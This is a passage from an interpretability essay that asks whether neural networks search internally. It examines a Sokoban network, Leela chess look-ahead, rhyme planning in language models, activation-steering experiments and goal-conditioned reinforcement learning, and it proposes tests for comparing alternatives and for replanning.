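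Selection by score is the requirement with the clearest support. The stronger direction suppresses the weaker one, and removing the connections between them stops the network from selecting one. However, activity is a biased score. The inhibition favours some directions over others, which is how the network breaks ties, and straight paths gain more activity than paths with turns.

The network least clearly meets the requirement of an **explicitly represented objective**. Some channels mark the targets, and the kernels turn targets into positive activity and walls into negative activity. Together, these rank a route that reaches a target above one that ends at a wall. But the kernels that extend a route also pass its value along, so the network has no separate scorer that a programmer could take out and replace, as they could with the function U in best-of-n sampling. The objective could be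 represented in the target channels and the activity they produce, or it could be only implicit in the weights. The 2019 definition doesn't settle which reading is right.

### The missing step cost

Taufeeque and colleagues found no penalty for longer routes in the path channels. If the channels' activity faithfully estimated future reward, it would be lower for longer routes. Each push is a step, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a route with 13 pushes earns at least 0.6 less than one with 7.

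The network still usually takes the shorter route, because paths grow at a limited speed and a short one tends to connect first and then suppress the others. To show that timing was responsible, the researchers gave the network a head start on two routes of 13 and 7 squares, leaving two squares to fill on each. The network chose the longer route, which connected with more activity because its last stretch was straight. When they left three squares on the long route and two on the short one, it chose the short one.

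A race between routes can be part of a search, even if the network never compares the routes' quality. Breadth-first search, one of the simplest search algorithms, explores every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on. Because of this order, the first route it completes is a shortest one, so it only has to test whether it has reached the goal and never has to score routes by length. The Sokoban network seems to work in a similar way, except that its failed routes also actively weaken.

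In light of the experiment, the network's objective is probably best described as "complete a workable route to a target as soon as possible" rather than "earn the most reward". On ordinary levels the two nearly always favour the same route, so training put little pressure on the network to correct the difference. The researchers had to set the network's internal activity by hand to make the two favour different routes. The mismatch resembles the one in the red-door maze, though Taufeeque and colleagues call it benign.

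The network has a second output, an estimate of future reward that the training process uses to adjust the weights. The researchers think that this output roughly counts the active squares in the path channels. The network therefore appears to have information about the length of its plan but not to use it when choosing between routes.

### Plans for one box and plans for a level

The network handles each box largely separately, which limits what it can compare. In one training level described in the 2024 study, two boxes both have routes to the same target. The network pushes one onto it, takes it off, pushes the other on and repeats this indefinitely. Each route is fine by itself, but a search over complete solutions would reject the combination because every exchange uses steps and leaves the level unsolved.

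Such failures are rare, and the network usually copes when one box's route depends on another's. It also avoids many moves that would trap a box. In the 2024 study, researchers tried to force a box in a particular direction and succeeded only 49% of the time on average. The rate rose to 82.5% when they counted an attempt as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. They attribute much of the gap to the network avoiding moves that would trap a box. When they forced it onto a poor route and then stopped interfering, the network usually found a better one from that point.

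How the network coordinates the boxes is still unclear. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when it switches from one box to another, and they have no labels for 21 channels. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape sometimes changes which route the network selects, for no apparent reason. These unexplained parts might contain a comparison of whole solutions, or they might be a collection of rules of thumb.

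The claim is therefore best supported for the routes of individual boxes, where the network builds alternatives, strengthens or weakens them according to their outcomes, and acts on the strongest. For complete solutions, the evidence is compatible with search but doesn't establish it. It is reasonable to call the network a mesa-optimizer if an objective spread across target channels and kernels counts as explicit. Even then it is a very limited one, because its only known objective is to get boxes to targets.

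The Sokoban network still comes much closer to search than anything researchers have found in the rhyme experiments. They have identified the connections through which its alternatives compete and shown that a bad outcome further along a route can reverse the choice. Researchers have done neither for Claude 3.5 Haiku, although it also held two alternatives, "rabbit" and "habit".

### Look-ahead in a chess network

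Chess provides an earlier example of a network that represents future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. They removed the search and examined only the network that proposes moves, a transformer with 109 million parameters that treats each square of the board as a token.

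This network learned by imitating the results of tree searches run by an earlier version of Leela. It is a clear case of amortised optimisation, so its strong play does not prove that it searches internally. The researchers tested it on 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network did not. They focused on the third move of the best line, which is the player's next move after the opponent replies.

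Researchers patched in activity from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. Patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average in layer 10, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the landing square in a randomly initialised network. High accuracy is easier to reach on these puzzles because they include only positions that Leela solves and that have a single best line.

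Jenner and colleagues also found parts of Leela that seem to compute the consequences of the third move. Some attention heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from attending to the third move's landing square, the log-odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. Another head carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Future moves therefore influence Leela's choice of the present one, as the end of a Sokoban route influences its beginning. But the researchers followed only one line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several.

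Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The network's reliance on later moves varied greatly between types of position, and the seventh move seemed close to its limit. Cruz also used 609 puzzles to test whether the network considers alternative lines. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, which is good evidence that it represents both. However, as in the "habit" experiment, the network could have defaulted to the other line once the first was disrupted.

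Look-ahead also doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that Leela's priors, the preferences it absorbed from its training data, can override the look-ahead it has learned. A network that has learned to work out a good move can therefore still play a different one.

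## Tests for comparing alternatives and for replanning

When researchers disrupted one line of play in Leela, the network often chose the other, and when they suppressed "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model wrote "habit". Neither result tells us whether the network had compared its options. To find out whether a network evaluates alternatives, researchers can check four things separately:

1. The network represents several candidates at once.
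2. Each candidate carries a quantity that tracks how well it would serve.
3. Changing that quantity changes the choice.
4. More computation improves the choice.

The Sokoban network roughly passes all four when it plans a route for one box. The evidence from rhymes is much thinner.

### How far the rhyme evidence goes

Haiku represents more than one candidate, since features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break. Much smaller models can also hold information about an answer they don't give. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find a path between two points in a graph. Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy. They compressed the model's activity on the prompt into a short code, then calculated how much information the code contained about each path. On short problems that the model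 solved, the code contained 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy. On longer problems the ratio was 1.45.

These models therefore distinguish a usable alternative from a useless one, at least on average. But both correct paths were equally good, so the experiment could not reveal a preference between them. It also measured only what information was present, not whether the unused path influenced the answer.

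In Haiku, the obvious candidate for a score is the activity of each word's feature. Cues from the first line add to this activity, so it probably tracks how well a word rhymes. A search over lines would also have to take account of how good a line could lead up to the word. To test for this, researchers could have the model write many lines toward each candidate, ask readers to rate them, and take the best rating as the candidate's value V. Over a large set of couplets, they could then fit

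$$a_1 - a_2 = b_0 + b_1(r_1 - r_2) + b_2(V_1 - V_2)$$

where a is a word's activity at the line break and r measures how well it rhymes. If b₂ were close to zero, the activity would not reflect the quality of the possible lines. A positive b₂ would fit a search, but it would also fit an amortised model that had learned which words tend to end good lines.

Changing the activity of the word features changes the ending, but it may not change a score. Suppose the model scores both words in an early layer and records the winner by activating the "rabbit" feature. Suppressing that feature would then override the decision without affecting the scores. A better test would be to alter whatever represents the quality of the "habit" line, leave the word features alone, and see whether the model switches.

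None of the rhyme experiments varied how much computation the model could do before choosing. In a transformer, the natural thing to vary is the number of layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a construction for depth-first search, which follows one path until it fails and then backs up. With k layers, the construction can look ahead

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps, which is 3 steps with four layers and 33 with eight. The paper also proves that gradient-based training can find this construction, given carefully chosen examples of written reasoning.

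Models seem to find such strategies much less easily without that help. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tests them on star graphs, where several arms lead out from a centre and the model must choose the one that reaches a goal. Each model trains on problems of a single depth and gets a learning signal only if it completes every hidden step correctly. The models discovered deeper strategies than earlier work had suggested, but fell well short of small transformers also trained on easier problems, which can plan at least 15 steps ahead in one pass through the network. A model can plan even 15 steps on a star graph without comparing alternatives, by tracing the only path back from the goal to the centre.

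### Whether the model checks its target

Injecting "green" at the line break tests whether a later part of the computation rejects a bad target. The model usually wrote toward the injected word, although presumably few of the poems needed a rhyme with "green" or "rabbit". The simplest explanation is that the writing stage takes its target as given, as in target-first generation.

That explanation does not specify how the model normally chooses its target. The model could compare several endings by the time it reaches the line break, store its choice there, and write toward it without checking again. An injection would then replace the stored choice after the comparison had finished.

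The model might also check its target while writing, but too weakly to resist the injection. Suppose a target the model forms by itself has an activity of 1, and the check subtracts 2 from any target that doesn't rhyme. The check would eliminate every non-rhyming target the model formed by itself. But if researchers injected "green" with an activity of 10, 8 would remain after the check, and the model would write toward "green" as if no check existed.

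The published details don't rule this out. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that the Haiku study gives no numerical steering strength. In Jacopin's own experiments on small open models, the most effective strength varied 25-fold between set-ups. In one set-up, injecting a different feature raised the target word's probability 33,860-fold instead of 3.5-fold. The failed injections in Haiku might also have been informative, because if a check caused them, many of those lines should have ended on a correct rhyme. However, the study prints only the successes.

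Some models recover from steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama 3.3 70B ordinary questions while steering it with an unrelated feature at every token. In one case, the model started explaining probability by discussing body positions, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered responses, compared with less than 1% for each of four smaller models. It never restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. Successful restarts were most common at intermediate steering strengths, since weak steering left little to correct and strong steering made the text repetitive.

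Strong steering can therefore hide a real ability to recover, but most of this ability seems to come from reading the text. When McKenzie and colleagues removed the steering and started the model's answer with its own off-topic text, the model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% when steering continued. About 95% of the unsteered restarts succeeded, compared with about half of the steered ones. In a couplet, reading the text would reveal the problem too late, because a sensible line heading toward "green" shows no mistake until its last word.

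Reading the text may not fully explain the recovery. Under continued steering, text after a restart scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 for text after an on-topic opening of the same length. Suppressing 26 features associated with self-correction reduced the number of responses with a restart by 25%, while suppressing random features did not reduce it. Internal activity may help the model stay on topic, or the wording of a correction may be a better cue than ordinary text.

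To test whether a model checks for rhyme when writing couplets, researchers could inject rhyming and non-rhyming words at a range of matched strengths. Rhyming words should take effect at lower strengths even without a check, because the first line already supports them. Tracking the injected activity through later layers and tokens would be more informative. If the model only adds up cues, a non-rhyming word such as "green" will get no support from the first line. If the model checks the rhyme, it should actively suppress "green", and this suppression should disappear when the first line ends in a word such as "seen".

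### Why suppressing "rabbit" is not replanning

To replan, a model has to detect that its target no longer works, drop it and form another. In the suppression experiment, the researchers both chose to remove "rabbit" and removed it, though nothing in the poem had made it a bad ending. The model supplied only the replacement, which was already active at the line break.

The experiment shows that a second target can take over and reshape the line, which replanning requires, but not that the model would ever switch targets by itself.

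Replanning is also more awkward for a transformer than for the Sokoban network, which updates the same grid of numbers on every round. After a transformer has processed the line break, computation at later tokens can use the activity there but can't change it. To replace "rabbit", the model would have to form a new target at a later token and stop using the old one. Researchers who looked only at the line break would miss the switch.

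### The prolepsis study

Jacopin (2026) argues in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that small transformers do not revise their choices. Jacopin uses "prolepsis" to mean that a model commits to an answer in its early layers, certain attention heads carry the commitment forward, and no later layer reverses it, even when the answer is wrong.

The main experiments use Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one, Gemma completes a four-line poem whose third line ends in "about". Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected one for "around", trying each token position in turn. The probability that the next word would be "around" was about 5 in 100 million at every position except the last, where it rose to 0.457. This was one of the better results, since only nine injected words reached a probability of 0.1 across 136 combinations of poem and injected word.

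To find out what carries the decision, Jacopin measured how the intervention changed the attention of all 208 heads in Gemma. The largest change was in head 5 of layer 21, whose attention to the steered token fell from 0.32 to 0.27. A head in layer 20 attended more to that token. These measurements, from a single poem, show which heads respond to the intervention. To show that a head carries the decision, a researcher would have to change that head's output and check whether the model's output changes.

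Jacopin then tested whether later layers could reverse the commitment. While still injecting "around" from layer 22 onward, Jacopin added a feature for "back" at layers 23 to 25, at up to twice the strength. The probability of "around" rose slightly, from 0.457 to 0.509, while that of "back" never exceeded 0.000014. The response of the layer-21 head did not change at all, which Jacopin takes as evidence that the commitment is irrevocable. But a transformer computes layer 21 before layer 23, so nothing added at the later layers could have affected that head.

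The failure of "back" is also weak evidence about replanning. The experimenter supplied both the commitment and the contradiction and kept the commitment active throughout, so the model never had to detect that its target was unworkable. A useful control would be to inject "back" by itself at those layers and check whether it can determine the output, since some features have far more effect than others.

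The paper reports a similar pattern when Llama recalls facts. Jacopin replaced the activity at the words naming a subject with activity from a prompt about a different subject. This changed 22.5% of predictions when done in the first four layers and none of 596 in the last four. The paper concludes that the decision is irrevocable by layer 12. But attention heads may already have copied the information to the final token by then. If so, the experiment shows when activity at the subject's words stops affecting the answer, not whether the model could still change its answer.

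The revised version withdraws or weakens several claims. It now states that the effective position is the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme, rather than the line break as in Haiku. The idea that models can "search" within 16 layers but need more to commit is now presented only as a hypothesis. It came partly from seeing rhyme words appear in Llama's middle layers and then fade. Those words are candidates, but the study found nothing that scored them.

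In the later study, Jacopin found that the features "suppressed" at the last token had not been active there. The intervention had only pushed the output toward one word and away from others. Jacopin also let the models write the whole last line while steering at the line break. In Gemma 2 2B, steering with features from one of two transcoders made the injected word "around" the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends on the poem's original rhyme. Replacing all of Gemma's activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

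These models therefore show no sign of a target at the line break that they could later revise. Their persistence after the last token is what we would expect if they choose the word just before writing it. Even if larger models commit early and permanently, this would be evidence against replanning but not against search, because a model could compare its options before committing.

### Backtracking in models that reason without words

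The most direct sign of revision inside a language model comes from a different kind of transformer, one that works through a problem in its internal activity over many steps instead of writing out its reasoning. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) gave such a model multiple-choice questions and decoded the probability it assigned to each answer at each step. The probability first spread over several answers, then settled provisionally on one, which the model either kept or switched away from.

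The model switched answers on 32% of questions, usually from the wrong answer closest in meaning to the correct one. Accuracy was 34% higher on those questions than on the rest. When Cui and Ye replaced the wrong answers with implausible ones, the initial phase became 54% shorter. These results match the four checks better than anything from the rhyme experiments, since the model holds several candidates and takes longer when they are hard to tell apart.

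The results could still be explained without a search. A model that gradually gathers evidence for each answer could also change its leading answer and finish sooner when the alternatives are poor. The accuracy figures compare different questions, so we can't tell from them how the model would have done on the same question if it had been unable to switch. The model is also given all the candidates in the question, whereas a poet has to think of the rhymes.

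*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives a further reason for caution by re-examining Coconut, another model that reasons internally. Earlier researchers had described Coconut as exploring several paths through a graph at once, but matched control models reproduced or reversed the patterns behind this description. The patterns were therefore not specific to the mechanism thought to cause them. A stronger test of Cui and Ye's model would be to change the activity behind the leading answer partway through and see whether the model recovers.

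### A forced-opening experiment

If a model has already selected the ending of a couplet, researchers can test whether it replans by writing opening words for the second line that cannot lead to that ending, then letting the model finish the line.

Almost any opening can lead to "rabbit" if the line is long enough, so the prompt should fix the line's length. Suppose it asks for a second line of exactly six words after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The researchers first confirm, by suppressing it, that "rabbit" is the target at the line break. They then type "Munching carrots had become". Two words remain, and "a habit" completes the line, while no sensible pair of words ends in "rabbit". In a control condition, they type "He hopped off like", which "a rabbit" can complete.

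A change of target would not be enough to establish a search. A model that only conditions on the text could change its target because the opening is more typical of lines that end in "habit". If w is the forced opening and t the target, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(t \mid x, w) = \frac{p(t \mid x)\, p(w \mid x, t)}{\sum_{t'} p(t' \mid x)\, p(w \mid x, t')}$$

Suppose that "rabbit" starts with a probability of 0.6 and "habit" with 0.4, and that the forced opening appears in 0.1% of lines that end in "rabbit" and 1% of lines that end in "habit". The probability of "habit" then rises from 0.4 to 0.87, although the model has not compared any possible endings. It has only learned which openings and endings go together. A search would instead ask which ending is best from here:

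$$t^*(x,w) = \arg\max_t V(t; x,w)$$

where V is the quality of the best line that starts with w, ends in t and has the required length.

The two usually agree, because good writers avoid openings they can't complete. Changing the permitted length can make them differ. If the prompt asks for ten words, the same opening can continue with "the favourite pastime of the rabbit", so "rabbit" is workable again. The comparison should include only couplets in which the target at the line break is "rabbit" under both limits.

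| Forced opening | Target fixed at the line break | Target re-estimated from familiar wording | Search over endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Munching carrots had become", six words | Stays on "rabbit" and produces a bad line | Moves toward "habit" | Moves to "habit" |
| The same opening, ten words | Stays on "rabbit" | Moves toward "habit" about as much | Has much less reason to leave "rabbit" |
| "Holes are what hungry", six words | Stays on "rabbit" | Moves toward "inhabit" if the wording suggests it | Moves to "inhabit", as in "hares inhabit" |
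| "True to habit, like", six words | Stays on "rabbit" | May move toward "habit", which the opening mentions | Stays on "rabbit" |

The "inhabit" case also tests which word replaces "rabbit". A model that falls back on the word that was second strongest at the line break should switch to "habit" whether or not it fits. A model that searches should drop "rabbit" at the word that rules out the last good line ending in it, whereas one that re-estimates its target should shift as the wording increasingly suggests a different one. A model that only looks up the rhyme near the end, as Qwen3 seems to, may show no target until then.

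To track the target, researchers would measure the activity for each candidate at every token of the opening, then suppress or replace that activity wherever the target seems to change. Without this second step, they might mistake a word merely associated with the opening for a new target. They should also count explicit restarts separately, since the results from Llama 3.3 70B suggest that a model may detect a strange opening from its text. With 200 couplets per condition, the margin of error on a rate would be at most about seven percentage points.

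If "rabbit" remained the target whenever the opening ruled it out, that would be good evidence against replanning in that model. If the target changed, the model would have replanned, but perhaps only by conditioning on the new text. A change that depended on whether the remaining words could still reach "rabbit" would be much better evidence of search. Even then, an amortised model could produce the same pattern without search if its training had covered enough combinations of openings and line lengths.

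Ma and Rui's patching tests already include parts of this experiment. They supplied the first few words of each second line, such as "and hoped that", but chose words that suited either rhyme. They also found that replacing activity at the tokens after the line break never redirected the rhyme, even in Gemma 3 27B. Gemma is therefore a useful open model to test, because if a new target at one of those tokens began to control the rhyme, the change would be easy to distinguish from the model's usual behaviour.

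The closest result comes from Hanna and Ameisen, who gave Qwen3 models lines that the models had written while steered toward another rhyme, with only the last word missing. With the steering off, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. But they could have done this by looking up the sound of the first line just before writing the last word, and the researchers did not track whether the models had held one target and replaced it with another.

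## Tests with goals that training did not supply

A model that doesn't search could pass the forced-opening test if its training had covered similar cases, so a stricter test would use goals that training did not supply. A search can reuse its model of what each action leads to for any goal it can score. A conditioned policy maps a situation and a goal directly to an action, and it is reliable only near the goals in its training data.

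### From A to C

Suppose a robot learns from records of past trips. From A, one road leads to B and another to a dead end, D. Of every ten trips that start at A, eight end at D and two at B. Other trips run from B to C, but no trip runs from A to C. The robot is then tested on getting from A to C.

The only information a search needs is where each road leads. It checks both roads out of A, finds that D is a dead end and that B leads to C, and selects the road to B.

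A conditioned policy that imitates the records learns how often past trips took each action, given where they were and where they ended up. By Bayes' rule, this is

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\beta(a \mid s)\,P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

Here β(a | s) is how often trips in state s took action a, and P(g | s, a) is the chance that they then reached goal g. For a trip from A to B, the formula gives the road to B a probability of 0.2 × 1 / 0.2 = 1. For a trip from A to C, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the records don't determine an answer.

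The network will still produce an output. If it treats C as similar to B, it will take the right road. If it ignores the unfamiliar goal and follows the pattern of the earlier trips, it will go to D 80% of the time. If eight of the ten trips had gone to B instead, the same habit would usually have led it to take the road to C, which would have looked like planning.

Dynamic programming can find the right road without any search during the test. As in planning as inference, it values each action by the state it leads to:

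$$Q(s,a,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s' = g \\ \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a',g) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where s′ is the next state and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant goals worth less. If γ is 0.9 and the goal is C, the road from B to C has a value of 1, so the road from A to B has a value of 0.9 and the road to D has a value of 0. A network that learns these values in training can go straight to B. The base optimizer has already joined the two trips, so a correct journey from A to C does not prove that the finished network searches.

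Reinforcement learning researchers call this joining "stitching". *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a kind of generalisation in which every state and every goal appears in training, but some state-goal pairs never occur in the same trip.

### Learning from relabelled outcomes

Goal-conditioned supervised learning treats any trip a robot makes as a good example of how to reach the place where it ended, even if the robot was trying to go somewhere else. Researchers take a state and an action from a recorded trip and label a later state from the same trip as the goal. They then train a network to predict the action from the state and the goal. In return-conditioned learning, the label is instead the return, which is the total reward the attempt earned. *RvS* (2021) describes both methods in a common framework. The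 Decision Transformer, the best-known return-conditioned system, also uses the history of the episode. To use a return-conditioned system, a researcher specifies a high return and the network predicts what to do.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved that this can work under certain conditions. Actions must have nearly predictable results, the requested return must occur often enough in the data, and the request must fall by the amount of each reward as it arrives. The average return then falls short of the request by at most

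$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

where ε is the chance that a step has an unexpected result, α is the share of episodes that earned the requested return, and H is the number of steps. With ε = 0.001, α = 0.1 and ten steps, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a maximum return of 10. If only 1% of episodes earned the requested return, the limit rises to 10.2 and guarantees nothing.

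The conditions fail when no recorded episode contains the whole solution. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this by simulating a point that moves around a wall. In an easy dataset, some trips led from the start to the middle of the route and others led from there to the goal. A simple return-conditioned policy did almost as well as dynamic programming by following the most common route until it reached states from which the data showed the way to the goal. In a harder version, the researchers added trips that left the start in the wrong direction, and the policy failed. The Decision Transformer failed even the easy version because it had learned to continue each trip as the recorded ones did. One of the two dynamic programming methods they tried also struggled with the harder version.

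Success can also be too rare to learn from. In one of the paper's examples, where the results of actions have no randomness, a return-conditioned policy needs about 10^(H/2) episodes of H steps each to learn the right first action, or about ten billion episodes when H is 20. Dynamic programming needs only enough examples of each individual step.

A policy conditioned on success can also learn to copy actions that succeeded only by luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an agent a choice between a safe action that always earns 1 and two gambles. The first gamble earns 1 half the time but has an average return of −2.5, and the second never earns exactly 1. If the data contains each action equally often, a third of the episodes that earned 1 used the first gamble. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 will therefore take that gamble a third of the time and earn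 (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) = −0.17 on average. More data doesn't help, because the policy has learned the proportions correctly.

Paster and colleagues corrected this by grouping episodes so that the groups carried no information about luck, then conditioning the policy on each group's average return. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, this raised performance from −0.02 to 1.00 on the gamble, from 0.80 to 0.99 on Connect Four, and from 0.57 to 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048. The improved policy still maps a requested return to an action, so it avoids the error without searching.

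Luck has little effect on how a couplet turns out but more on how a conversation does, and Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks with unpredictable outcomes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes these weaknesses as fundamental limitations of return conditioning.

### Whether more data, scale or a different design helps

Ghugare and colleagues trained Decision Transformers on ten times as much data and, separately, gave them more layers. Neither change improved performance much on unseen pairs of states and goals. They also found that most test pairs in a popular set of maze tasks had occurred together in the training data, so earlier successes on those mazes had not required stitching.

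Changing the goals in the data did help. If a record shows a trip from A to B, the researchers look for another trip that passes near B, choose a later point C on it, and change the first trip's goal to C. The policy then learns to head for B when it is at A and the goal is C. This improved performance by up to 2.5 times. However, *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) points out that the method can choose unreachable goals, for example when two points are close together but on opposite sides of a wall.

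In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) replace the search for nearby points with a generative model that predicts where a robot could end up if it combined behaviour from different trips. The researchers use those predictions as extra training goals. Average success rose from 31% to 79% on navigation tasks, from 29% to 56% when the policy worked from images, and from 13% to 52% on manipulation tasks. The generative model is needed only in training. Afterwards, the policy reaches goals that no recorded trip connected to its starting point, without a search. Both methods make unfamiliar pairs of starting point and goal familiar to the policy before the test.

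Larger networks can help too, at least in some settings. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that carry boxes around an open grid. In one test, agents that had learned to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. An agent trained with a form of dynamic programming was nearly perfect with one box but never succeeded with four. It sometimes carried a box into the final quarter too early, which created an arrangement it had never seen. Agents that learned only from the outcomes of whole episodes did badly even with one box.

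In another test, one of three boxes was always in place during training, and the agents then had to move all three. Every possible arrangement of the boxes was familiar to the agents, and only its pairing with the goal was new. Most agents of both kinds did well, and enlarging the network that estimates values improved performance further. Forcing estimated distances to obey the triangle inequality made performance worse.

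The two results on scale are compatible. Ghugare and colleagues enlarged policies that imitate fixed records. Bortkiewicz and colleagues enlarged value estimators in agents that gathered 500 million steps of their own experience, and tested scale only where all the states were familiar. These agents score the six available actions at each step but do not plan a sequence of moves, so their success does not require a search over plans either.

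Another design divides a long trip into shorter ones. On one maze benchmark made of short recorded trips, *MSPR* (2026) reports a score of 45 for plain goal-conditioned imitation and 93 for a method that sets intermediate goals. A network that has learned to output B as the first stop on the way to C can use two mappings it has already learned, one from the start to B and one from B to C. It may have learned to output B without comparing any routes.

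An agent can also fail on a new goal for reasons unrelated to the goal. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that giving navigation agents exact shortest-path information about the goal, or even a random code for it, barely changed how often they succeeded. The same kind of change to the agents' information about their own position more than doubled their success rate in one large maze.

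### When search fails on a new goal

Search has an advantage only if its model of consequences is accurate for the new goal. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with planners that search by sampling sequences of actions, predicting their outcomes and refining the most promising ones. The planners make these predictions with a world model, a network trained to predict what an action will do.

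One world model learned from recordings of an expert pushing a block into place. Whenever the expert was far from the block, it moved toward the block, so the model could predict the next image without using the action it was given. Its prediction could then approach

$$\hat{T}(s' \mid s, a) \approx \sum_{a'} T(s' \mid s, a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)$$

where T is what each action really does and π is how the expert behaves. The action a does not appear on the right-hand side. The model has learned what usually happens next, not what the action would cause.

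In the new task, the agent has to avoid the block. Every position and action appears in the recordings, but many of the combinations are rare, and the planner performs badly. Nam and colleagues built eight such variants of four standard tasks and found failures across several types of world model. Performance also fell when they supplied the true positions of objects instead of images, so poor vision was not the only problem.

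The same thing could happen to the robot at A. If nearly every recorded trip turned toward D, its world model might predict D whichever way the robot turned, and a search for C would find no route. Search and imitation learn from the same records, so both can fail on combinations that the records lack.

### Separate circuits for separate tasks

For language models, the evidence about unfamiliar goals is mostly indirect and comes from comparing the parts of a network that serve different tasks. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the Qwen3 models have "piecemeal planning abilities" and no single mechanism for planning. They suggest that training produces planning first for tasks that are common and do most to reduce the training loss. A model might therefore learn to choose "an" in anticipation of "accountant" but not learn to plan a rhyme. The successful circuits do share a pattern, in which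 features for the planned word activate features for the words that lead up to it.

Maar and colleagues found a similar division when they compared rhymes with answers to questions. They used questions whose answers take different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". In all 23 models, steering toward one answer at the question mark changed both the noun and the article before it. But the two attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma 2 9B contribute little to these answers, and a head in a later layer seems particularly important for them.

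These findings support an argument against a general planner. Such a planner would take the goal as an input and use the same machinery for every goal to compare ways of reaching it, so damaging that machinery should harm both rhymes and answers. If each task instead depends on its own parts, training has probably built a separate mapping for each task, and the model may have no mapping for a goal unlike those in training.

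The argument is only moderately strong. A rhyme needs a sound from the previous line, while an answer needs the meaning of a question, so different attention heads could fetch this information and pass it to a shared mechanism that compares alternatives. Maar and colleagues found that later MLP layers turn the information into words in both tasks, but they did not test whether the same parts of those layers do so in each. Even if the circuits are separate, each could contain a narrow search. The evidence therefore counts more against one general planner than against several specialised ones.

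### New words, new constraints and new criteria

Ordinary text resembles a set of relabelled trips, because every line that ends in "rabbit" is an example of how to reach "rabbit". A model could learn from such lines to write toward almost any common word. Whether a goal is new therefore depends on how it differs from the goals and situations in training. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) distinguishes new pairings of familiar states and goals from goals that lie outside the training data. For couplets, what is new can be the target word, the kind of constraint or the criterion of success.

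Injecting "green" into a poem that called for another rhyme paired a familiar word with a familiar kind of line in a new way. A stricter test would use an invented word. For example, the prompt could define a "snabbit" as a small furry animal and ask for a line that ends with it. But a model that represents "snabbit" much like "rabbit" could reuse the phrases it has learned for rabbits, so success with a new word is still weak evidence of search.

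A test could impose a new kind of constraint, such as requiring the second line to rhyme with "grab it" and contain as many words as its last word has letters. A line ending in "habit" must then have five words, and a line ending in "rabbit" must have six. Claude 3.5 Haiku's original line and its "habit" line are both one word too long, while "Munching carrots was his habit" and "He hopped off like a rabbit" both qualify. Learned ways of reaching each word are no longer enough, because the ending also determines the line's length. But a model could improvise by writing four or five words and then choosing whichever ending fits, so researchers would still have to check when it chose the last word.

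A new scoring rule can change which allowed line is best. Suppose the prompt awards one point for every letter "r" and subtracts three points for mentioning an animal, and the only choices are Haiku's two lines. "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" scores 0, and "His hunger was a powerful habit" scores 2. If the penalty for animals is only half a point, the "rabbit" line scores 2.5 and wins. A search that could calculate the score would switch to "rabbit" under the smaller penalty, while a model that has simply learned to avoid whatever a prompt penalises would choose "habit" both times.

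A model that fails this test could still be using search. The Sokoban network could plan across a 40×40 board once researchers strengthened its weights, but it has no input for telling it to keep boxes off the targets. A mesa-optimizer needs only one objective, so a model could search competently for ways to achieve that objective and be unable to adopt another.

### What a success would be worth

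Passing such a test is also hard to interpret, because language models train on so much text that outsiders can rarely be sure a goal is new. The maze tasks that Ghugare and colleagues examined had the same problem, even though the datasets were far smaller. Instruction training adds to the uncertainty by exposing models to many kinds of constraints and scoring rules.

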